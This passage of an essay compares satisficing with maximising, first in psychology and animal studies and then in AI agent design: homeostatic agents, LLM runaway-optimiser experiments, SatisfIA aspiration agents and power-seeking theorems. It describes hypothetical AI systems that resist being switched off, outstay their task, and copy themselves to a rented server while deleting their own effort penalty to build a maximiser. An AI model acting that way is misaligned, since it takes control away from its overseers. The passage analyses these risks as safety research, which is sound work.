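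The LessWrong thread relied on findings like these, but they don't support the view that everybody chooses by tolerances. If the scale does measure maximising, some people try to maximise. But the students with high scores may instead have had higher aspiration levels. A student who hoped for $50,000 would be disappointed with $44,500, and one who wanted at least $35,000 would be pleased with $37,100, even if both were satisficing.

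Other psychologists have questioned what the scale measures. In 2008, Gergana Nenkov and colleagues separated its questions into three groups: having high standards, searching through many alternatives, and finding decisions difficult. People who find decisions difficult will probably feel worse while making one, whatever rule they use, so the questions about difficulty may account for part of the scale's link with unhappiness. In the same year, Dalia Diab and colleagues published a scale that concentrates on wanting the best, and its link with unhappiness was much weaker.

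The study of job seekers also can't establish that maximising makes people unhappy, because the researchers didn't assign students to different ways of choosing. Anxiety may make some students both search for longer and feel less satisfied with whatever they find. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to get similar people to search in different ways and compare how they felt about the results.

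### Eating past the set point

Many people eat more than their bodies need, and some take harmful drugs. The editors of the journal *eLife* at first rejected Keramati and Gutkin's theory that reward is a fall in drive. One objection was that obesity and drug taking are clearly not homeostatic, which seemed to undermine the theory's basic assumptions.

Keramati and Gutkin replied by simulating overeating. They added a bonus, *T*, to the reward for very tasty food:

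reward = drive before − drive after + *T*.

Suppose drive is the squared distance from the set point and each bite moves the body by one unit. For an animal that is already *x* units above its set point, another bite earns

*x*² − (*x* + 1)² + *T* = *T* − 2*x* − 1.

If *T* is 7 and the animal considers only the next bite, it will eat three bites beyond the set point before the reward falls to zero. In the simulations, an agent given ordinary food settled at its set point, while one given tasty food with the same calories settled above it.

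This small addition can produce overeating, but it also weakens the theory. The proof that maximising reward keeps the body stable no longer holds once the reward includes the bonus *T*. If researchers can choose *T* after seeing how much an animal eats, they can fit almost any amount. Keramati and Gutkin justify the bonus with evidence that stimulating opioid receptors in the brain makes animals eat more fatty food. A proper test would require estimating *T* from such measurements and then predicting how far above its set point the animal will settle. The reply left drug addiction to a later publication.

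Another explanation is that animals respond to what they can sense, which may differ from what their bodies need. Keramati and Gutkin discuss an experiment that David McFarland published in 1969. Thirsty animals learnt to peck a green key for a drink. McFarland then disconnected the green key and introduced a yellow one. For one group the yellow key delivered water to the mouth, and for the other it delivered the same amount through a tube to the stomach. The first group quickly took to the yellow key and stopped pecking once they had drunk enough. The second group never took to it, although it would have relieved their thirst just as well.

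If reward were the actual fall in the body's need, both groups should have learnt to use the yellow key. The result rules out that theory and fits one in which taste and touch provide an estimate of how much a drink will help. Water delivered to the stomach still made animals stop drinking, however. The estimate can be wrong. Animals enjoy saccharin, which has no calories, and Keramati and Gutkin suggest this is because the sweet taste makes them overestimate its benefit.

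Whether overeating counts against a tolerance theory also depends on which variable the animal controls, which the test for the controlled variable can help identify. In the 1940s the physiologist Edward Adolph diluted rats' food with material they couldn't digest, and the rats ate more of it, which kept their energy intake fairly steady. That is good evidence that rats on plain food regulate energy, but it doesn't show that a person with a box of chocolates does too. If that person's weight goes up year after year and nothing they do brings it back down, their weight is not a controlled variable, at least not within healthy limits.

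### Curiosity on a full stomach

Animals and people also do many things when no need is pressing. Juechems and Summerfield's *Where does value come from?* gives the examples of a kitten chasing a piece of string and a commuter doing a crossword. An agent that only corrects deviations should rest once all its variables are within their bands.

Researchers who build learning agents usually deal with this by adding a reward for novelty or for learning something. Juechems and Summerfield note that this reward normally supplements the ordinary ones, so it doesn't explain where those come from. They propose that people acquire set points for goals such as financial security, moral worth and professional status, and try to keep all of them in balance. In one of their experiments, people had to keep two assets in balance, and their choices depended both on what was on offer and on which asset they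 needed more. But the task required balance, so this is weak evidence that people seek it elsewhere.

The danger is that researchers can invent a set point for anything. If someone climbs a mountain, a researcher could say that person has a set point for mountains climbed, but this would add nothing to the observation that the person climbed one.

Curiosity is easier to test if the controlled variable is stimulation, with boredom below the band and confusion or fear above it. An animal should then seek novelty more after a dull day than after an exciting one. If novelty is simply rewarding, the kind of day shouldn't matter. In the 1950s the psychologist Robert Butler kept monkeys in a dull box with a window they could open to look out. They opened it more often after several hours with nothing to see. This suggests that some curiosity works like an appetite, but it doesn't explain why a scientist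 who has been busy all day keeps thinking about a problem in the evening.

### The choices still to test

The evidence is strongest for quick, repeated choices that involve one quantity, such as the position of a cursor, the energy left in a game or the payoff from a deck of cards. In several of these, people behave as though they had a threshold. The evidence for a simple target is much weaker among taxi drivers, who make similar decisions with real money over many years.

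None of these experiments tests the central claim of Simon's rule for several variables, that doing well on one variable cannot make up for failing on another. The screening experiments come closer, but their participants were playing job seekers and didn't have to work in the jobs they chose. There is also little reliable evidence about no-win choices, since the main findings on putting off decisions may not hold up. Korn and Bach needed several hundred trials to tell their models apart, so their method can't be used for choices a person makes only a few times, such as a career or a spouse.

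A more practical experiment would use dinners. Researchers could ask people for their limits on cost and time, then offer them real meals a few weeks later. They would price a meal £1 above a person's limit and make it steadily more attractive, with better food or a much shorter wait. People with a firm limit should keep refusing it, while people who trade cost against other things should accept it at some point. The researchers could then check whether that point stays the same from week to week.

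## Building artificial agents with bounded goals

Psychologists have to infer people's limits from their choices, whereas someone who builds a machine can decide whether to write limits into it. In the LessWrong thread, pjeby warned against building machines that maximise utility. The independent researcher Roland Pihlakas has since worked out an alternative in some detail and, with colleagues, tested whether existing AI systems can stay within a range.

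### Enough paperclips

The standard example of a dangerous maximiser is a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Each extra paperclip raises its score, so it always has a reason to take metal, electricity and land away from other uses. A machine whose goal is to have between 95 and 105 paperclips in a box has no such reason once the box contains 100.

Pihlakas (2025), in *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing*, argues that bounded goals lower the stakes and so reduce the incentive for extreme actions. He also wants the goals to be conjunctive, meaning the agent must meet all of them and can't make up for a lack of water by eating more. One way to do this is to square the deviations before adding them up. Being 6 units short of water with enough food then gives a total of 36, while being 3 units short of each gives 18. The agent therefore has little reason to pursue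 one goal at the expense of the rest.

Pihlakas also expects a homeostatic agent to be easier to interrupt, because it has nothing left to do once all its variables are in range. A maximiser loses something whenever people switch it off, because it could have used the time to raise its score.

This argument works for tasks that end, but only once they are finished. A machine that has made only 60 of its 100 paperclips still has a reason to resist being turned off. So does one that has to keep a greenhouse warm through a cold night, since the temperature will drop without it. Pihlakas has planned test environments for interruption, but no experiment has yet confirmed the argument's prediction about bounded agents.

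### A fine for leaving the range

Designers often give a learning agent soft limits, like those in model predictive control. Candia-Rivera (2026), in *Interoceptive machine framework*, a review of ideas for machines that monitor their own internal state, gives a typical formula:

reward = task reward − λ × cost of deviations,

where λ determines how much the deviations matter. The agent then maximises this reward, just as Keramati and Gutkin's agent maximises the fall in its drive.

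Candia-Rivera suggests that the penalty may stop task success from making up for serious internal instability. The formula guarantees this only if the penalty is larger than any reward the task could bring. Suppose λ is 2 and overheating has an instability score of 5. A robot then loses 10 points by overheating, so it should accept a job worth 12 points even if the job ruins its motors. If the task reward has no upper limit, the robot still has an unbounded goal despite the penalty.

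### Staying fed on 25 squares

Pihlakas built eight main test environments, and Food Homeostasis is the simplest one in which the agent can have too much of something. The agent moves around a map of 25 squares for 400 steps and can sense how much food is in its body. It earns points for eating but loses points whenever its food level is below a lower limit or above an upper one.

Suppose the limits are 4 and 8, each step on a food square adds 2 to the level, and every other step subtracts 1. An agent at level 5 steps onto the food and reaches 7. If it has learned only that food is good, it will stay for another step, reach 9 and lose points. To stay within the limits, it should walk away and come back three steps later, when its level is down to 4.

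Pihlakas tested three standard learning algorithms (DQN, PPO and A2C), each with three neural network designs. He trained each combination from scratch 100 times, for about a million steps each time. He also tested the language model GPT-4o mini, but only once because of the cost. It had 400 practice steps, then 400 steps on a new map without being shown its rewards. For comparison, he included an agent that moved at random and one that followed handwritten rules. The table gives average scores on changing maps.

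| Environment | Random moves | Best learning algorithm | GPT-4o mini | Handwritten rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food, with no upper limit | 0.85 | 19.88 | 19.95 | 19.90 |
| Food within limits | −90.75 | −90.68 | −92.75 | 8.20 |
| Food and drink within limits | −181.76 | −182.10 | −185.50 | 16.12 |

GPT-4o mini and the best learning algorithm did as well as the handwritten rules when there was no upper limit, but no better than chance when there were limits. On a map that never changed, the best algorithm's score improved to −72.91, which is still very poor. The handwritten rules show that a programmer who knows the limits can write rules that solve the task without learning.

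These agents may never have eaten or drunk at all, rather than being unable to stop eating. GPT-4o mini's score with two needs is exactly twice its score with one, and on the unchanging map, two of the A2C networks got exactly the same pair of scores. Agents that overate would have reached the food at different times and so got slightly different results. When Pihlakas added gold coins, which the agent could collect without limit, GPT-4o mini's score rose to about −169, which is consistent with it collecting gold while still neglecting both needs.

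### A hundred steps of potatoes

Failure on a map is hard to interpret because an agent may understand its limits but not find the food. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) therefore removed the map in *BioBlue* and tested two language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, with 10 trials of 100 steps for each task.

In the simplest homeostatic task, the model receives its current food level and replies with the number of potatoes to eat. The level also changes at random. After each step the model receives its rewards as text, and its instructions include the rule that small deviations from the target carry no penalty. In a harder version, the model maintains two independent levels and replies with two numbers.

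Both models mostly succeeded when they had one level to regulate. With two, they often did well at first and then began to consume far too much for one of the levels, and one model increased the amount at every step. Sometimes a model stopped correcting a level. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta report in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* that models usually did not recover after such a change, although they still had plenty of room in their context windows.

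Another task had no upper limits, but each further unit of a resource brought a smaller reward than the last, so the best policy was to collect two resources evenly. Both models often collected only one. They did much better when they were also told that balancing the two was beneficial, though some runs still went wrong after a good start.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose conclude that the models drift towards maximising a single quantity, but they also consider a simpler explanation for at least some of the failures. A language model produces its next answer from the text so far, and after 50 steps that text consists largely of its own earlier answers. If the last few were 3, 4 and 5, 6 is a natural continuation whether or not the model has a goal. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes a related problem in which a model's earlier output makes later mistakes more likely, and reports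 it in more realistic tasks such as online shopping.

One could test this by deleting the model's earlier answers from the text once a run has gone wrong. If the model immediately returns to sensible amounts, it was probably copying itself. If it keeps overeating, it becomes more plausible that it was maximising. Changing the instructions would also help, because they told the models to "optimise for the best rewards" even in the homeostatic tasks.

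The researchers prefer to examine individual runs because failures begin at different steps and involve different resources, so averages would hide them. This is reasonable for finding patterns, but makes it hard to judge how common the failures are. Both models were also small and from 2024, and later models may do better.

*Evaluating LLMs as Interpretable Controllers for Dynamical Systems* (2026) tested five language models on a more practical task: making a temperature follow a changing set point for about six hours by adjusting a heater and a fan once a minute. In some runs, the models also had to use one of the two devices as little as possible. Qwen-3 14B and GPT-4o did best, and the researchers then let these two test their plans in a simulator that projected ten minutes ahead. Since the target was a set point, the experiment didn't test whether the models would leave a variable alone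 while it stayed inside a band.

### Feeding the other agent

An agent with bounded goals may avoid interfering with the rest of the world, but it may also fail to help when others are in trouble. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, simulated two agents, only one of which had access to food. At each step, that agent could eat or pass food to its partner. Each agent's energy was either high or low. High energy had a one-in-ten chance of becoming low at each step, and then stayed low until the agent got food. The simulation ended if either agent's energy was low for ten steps in a row.

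The agent with the food learned to reduce its drive, which was about 0.05 when its energy was high and 3 when its energy was low. In one condition, it had no information about its partner. In a second, it could see the partner's energy. In a third, it could not see the partner's energy, but half of the partner's drive was added to its own. In a fourth, it could see the partner's energy and half of the partner's drive was added to its own.

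Over 20 runs of each condition, the agent kept its partner fed only when their drives were linked. Seeing that the partner was starving made no difference by itself, because an unlinked agent gains nothing from feeding it. When the agent's own energy is high and its partner's is low, passing food lowers the partner's drive by about 2.9. A linked agent counts half of this reduction, so passing is worth about 1.5 to it, though any agent that passes food takes a small risk that its own energy will drop. With both the link and the information, the agent learned to pass food mainly when the partner needed it.

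The result is unsurprising because it follows fairly directly from the reward, though it does illustrate a limit of Pihlakas's argument. Moderate goals reduce an agent's reasons to do harm, but they prevent harm to others only if the others' condition is among the agent's controlled variables.

### Four to five apples

SatisfIA, a project led by Jobst Heitzig at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, aims to build agents that do not maximise a reward. Each agent instead receives an *aspiration*, such as bringing home between 4 and 5 apples on average. The agent uses a model of the world to work out the lowest and highest expected totals it could still reach after each action, and chooses actions that keep the aspiration achievable.

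In one of the project's examples, an agent can walk to a market, take public transport, or stay at home. Public transport arrives before closing time only two times in three. At the market, the agent buys one or two packs of three apples. The expected number of apples is therefore between 3 and 6 if it walks, between 2 and 4 if it takes public transport, and 0 if it stays at home.

Suppose the aspiration is 4 to 5. The agent can start by walking, because every value from 4 to 5 is then still within reach. At the market, one pack would give it 3 apples and two packs would give it 6, and both are outside the range. So it tosses a coin, which gives an expected total of

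½ × 3 + ½ × 6 = 4.5.

No utility function for apples could make an agent prefer the coin toss to both certain results, because the expected utility of the toss is halfway between theirs. The aspiration therefore violates the independence axiom.

The agent has fulfilled its aspiration, although it never comes home with 4 or 5 apples. The same weakness made the Mill cottage acceptable to a guest who looked only at the average temperature. SatisfIA gives a more alarming case. An agent asked to restore the Earth's earlier average temperature could meet its target on average by causing either an ice age or a runaway greenhouse effect, with the right probabilities. The project's algorithm looks for intermediate actions to avoid such extremes, but it guarantees only the average.

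*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar guarantee for several quantities at once. For instance, an agent that has to buy ten pieces of fruit for at most €1 each never combines the number of apples, the number of oranges and the cost into one score. The proof assumes that the agent's model is correct, that there are finitely many possible states, and that no state can occur twice.

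An aspiration usually leaves many acceptable plans. The agent could also take public transport and buy two packs if it arrives, for an expected total of 4 apples. With this plan it would come home with nothing one time in three, whereas walking always gets it at least 3 apples. Dima and colleagues suggest several criteria for choosing among such plans. The agent can prefer results that vary less, or actions that resemble those of a trusted person. It can also avoid states from which it would be able to make the future very unpredictable.

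Dima and colleagues advise making an agent more likely to choose plans with better safety scores, rather than having it always take the best one. Any such score is probably imperfect, so an agent that pursued it to the limit would again be maximising the wrong thing. If two actions have safety losses of 1 and 2, for example, the agent might choose them with probabilities proportional to e⁻¹ and e⁻², or 73 and 27 per cent. They add that choosing randomly among adequate actions is a safety measure, since a random action is very unlikely to be special in a harmful way. However, the risk accumulates over repeated choices. If one acceptable action in a thousand is disastrous, an agent that makes a thousand such choices has a 63 per cent chance of taking at least one disastrous action.

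Simple safety criteria can also fail in unexpected ways. In an example from the SatisfIA project, an agent has a week to collect 14 apples and can harvest at most six a day. A rule meant to keep its remaining target away from extreme values made it harvest six on each of the first two days. A rule meant to keep each day's harvest moderate made it do nothing for four days, then harvest two, six and six. Both rules were applied only one step ahead, and the project has since proposed rules that cover more steps. The numerical experiments of Dima and colleagues measure how much computation the method needs, so whether these criteria make an agent safer is still untested.

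### One more camera

In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that a machine whose goal was to make exactly a million paperclips would never be completely certain that it had succeeded, so it might go on building equipment to recount them.

Suppose a machine has a utility of 1 if the number of paperclips is within a target range and 0 otherwise. It checks the number with a camera that leaves a 1 per cent chance of an unnoticed mistake, and each additional camera divides this chance by 100. A second camera then raises the machine's expected utility by 0.0099, and a third by 0.000099. The gains soon become tiny but never reach zero, so if nothing else affects its utility, the machine should keep adding cameras until it has turned the whole planet into them.

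One possible reply is to penalise the machine for each camera it buys. If the penalty is 0.001 per camera, the second is worth buying and the third isn't. But the designer then has to set a penalty for everything the machine might use, including things nobody thought of. Another reply is to require only a 99.9 per cent chance of being in range. The second camera achieves this, so the machine has no reason to buy more, but the rule doesn't forbid it to buy a thousand.

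Pihlakas argues that safety measures should themselves have diminishing returns, so that the agent turns to its other goals before perfecting any one measure. He also notes that people who order 100 paperclips normally want to take them away, so the machine doesn't have to guard them forever. This reasoning works for a delivery, but not for a machine that has to keep a reservoir within safe limits for 50 years.

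SatisfIA's agents avoid the problem differently. They have fulfilled the aspiration once the expected total is in range, so greater certainty adds nothing. The problem would return if a designer also told them to minimise the spread of results, which is one more reason to use that criterion only as a mild preference.

### Hiring a maximiser

An agent that is content with "good enough" may still create another agent that isn't. One critic imagines a machine that wants exactly 100 paperclips in a bin but dislikes effort. It won't build a fortress around the bin, because that is too much work for a tiny gain in certainty. But with very little work, it could rent a server, copy its program there, and delete the part of the copy that makes effort unpleasant. The copy would then build the fortress.

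Pihlakas doubts that the original agent could do this without penalty. In his view, the agent stays responsible for whatever its copy does, and a fortress that used up resources or hurt people would push the original agent's other variables out of range. This would deter the agent if it monitors those variables and foresees the damage. An agent that monitors only paperclips and effort would have no reason to reject the plan.

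An agent that takes any acceptable option could build a maximiser just because that option is acceptable and comes up early in its search. SatisfIA acknowledges that its agents would need a further rule against causing others to maximise, but leaves this outside the project's scope. Such a rule would be hard to write, since an agent that hires a company to deliver apples has arguably caused somebody to maximise profit.

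Pihlakas plans to test delegation in an environment where the main agent can create two types of helper, one of which is a runaway maximiser, and has to learn which type is safe. This would show whether the agent can recognise a harmful helper. It would also be useful to know whether the agent still refuses a harmful helper that improves the agent's own score.

### Three reasons to stay switched on

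Alexander Turner and Prasad Tadepalli proved in 2022 that many decision rules besides exact maximisation, including some forms of satisficing, also produce a tendency to seek power.

Suppose an agent can let people switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and then bring about any one of three others. Its goal assigns the values 10, 6, 3 and 1 to the four outcomes in one of 24 possible orders. A maximiser lets people switch it off only if the switch-off outcome has the value 10, which is true in 6 of the 24 orders.

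A satisficer that picks at random among the outcomes worth at least 5 always has two to choose from. Being switched off is one of them in 12 of the 24 orders, and the agent then picks it half the time. So on average it stays on three times out of four, just as the maximiser does, because staying on leads to three of the four outcomes and each is equally likely to be acceptable.

The theorem has two main conditions. Staying on must offer several copies of the outcomes available from being switched off. The decision rule must also be *retargetable*, which roughly means that if a goal makes the agent favour being switched off, swapping that outcome's value with the value of any of the others makes it favour staying on. If there are three copies, the orders that favour staying on then outnumber those that favour being switched off by at least three to one. The maximiser favours staying on in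 18 orders and being switched off in 6. The satisficer favours staying on in 12 orders and being switched off in none, and is equally likely to choose either option in the other 12.

The theorem counts possible goals but doesn't predict which ones designers will choose. A designer who wants an agent to accept being switched off won't pick its goal at random. But designers can't rely on having chosen a goal carefully if they don't know exactly what goal the agent acquired in training.

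A different rule for ties can also break the second condition. Suppose the satisficer always lets people switch it off when that outcome is acceptable, and considers other outcomes only when it isn't. It then accepts being switched off in 12 of the 24 orders instead of an average of 6. If its aspiration level is 2 instead of 5, three of the four outcomes are acceptable, and it accepts being switched off in 18. A maximiser can rarely use this rule, because its best outcome is rarely tied with another. The rule still depends on limits that make being switched off acceptable, and a machine that has to keep a greenhouse warm all night would not have such limits.
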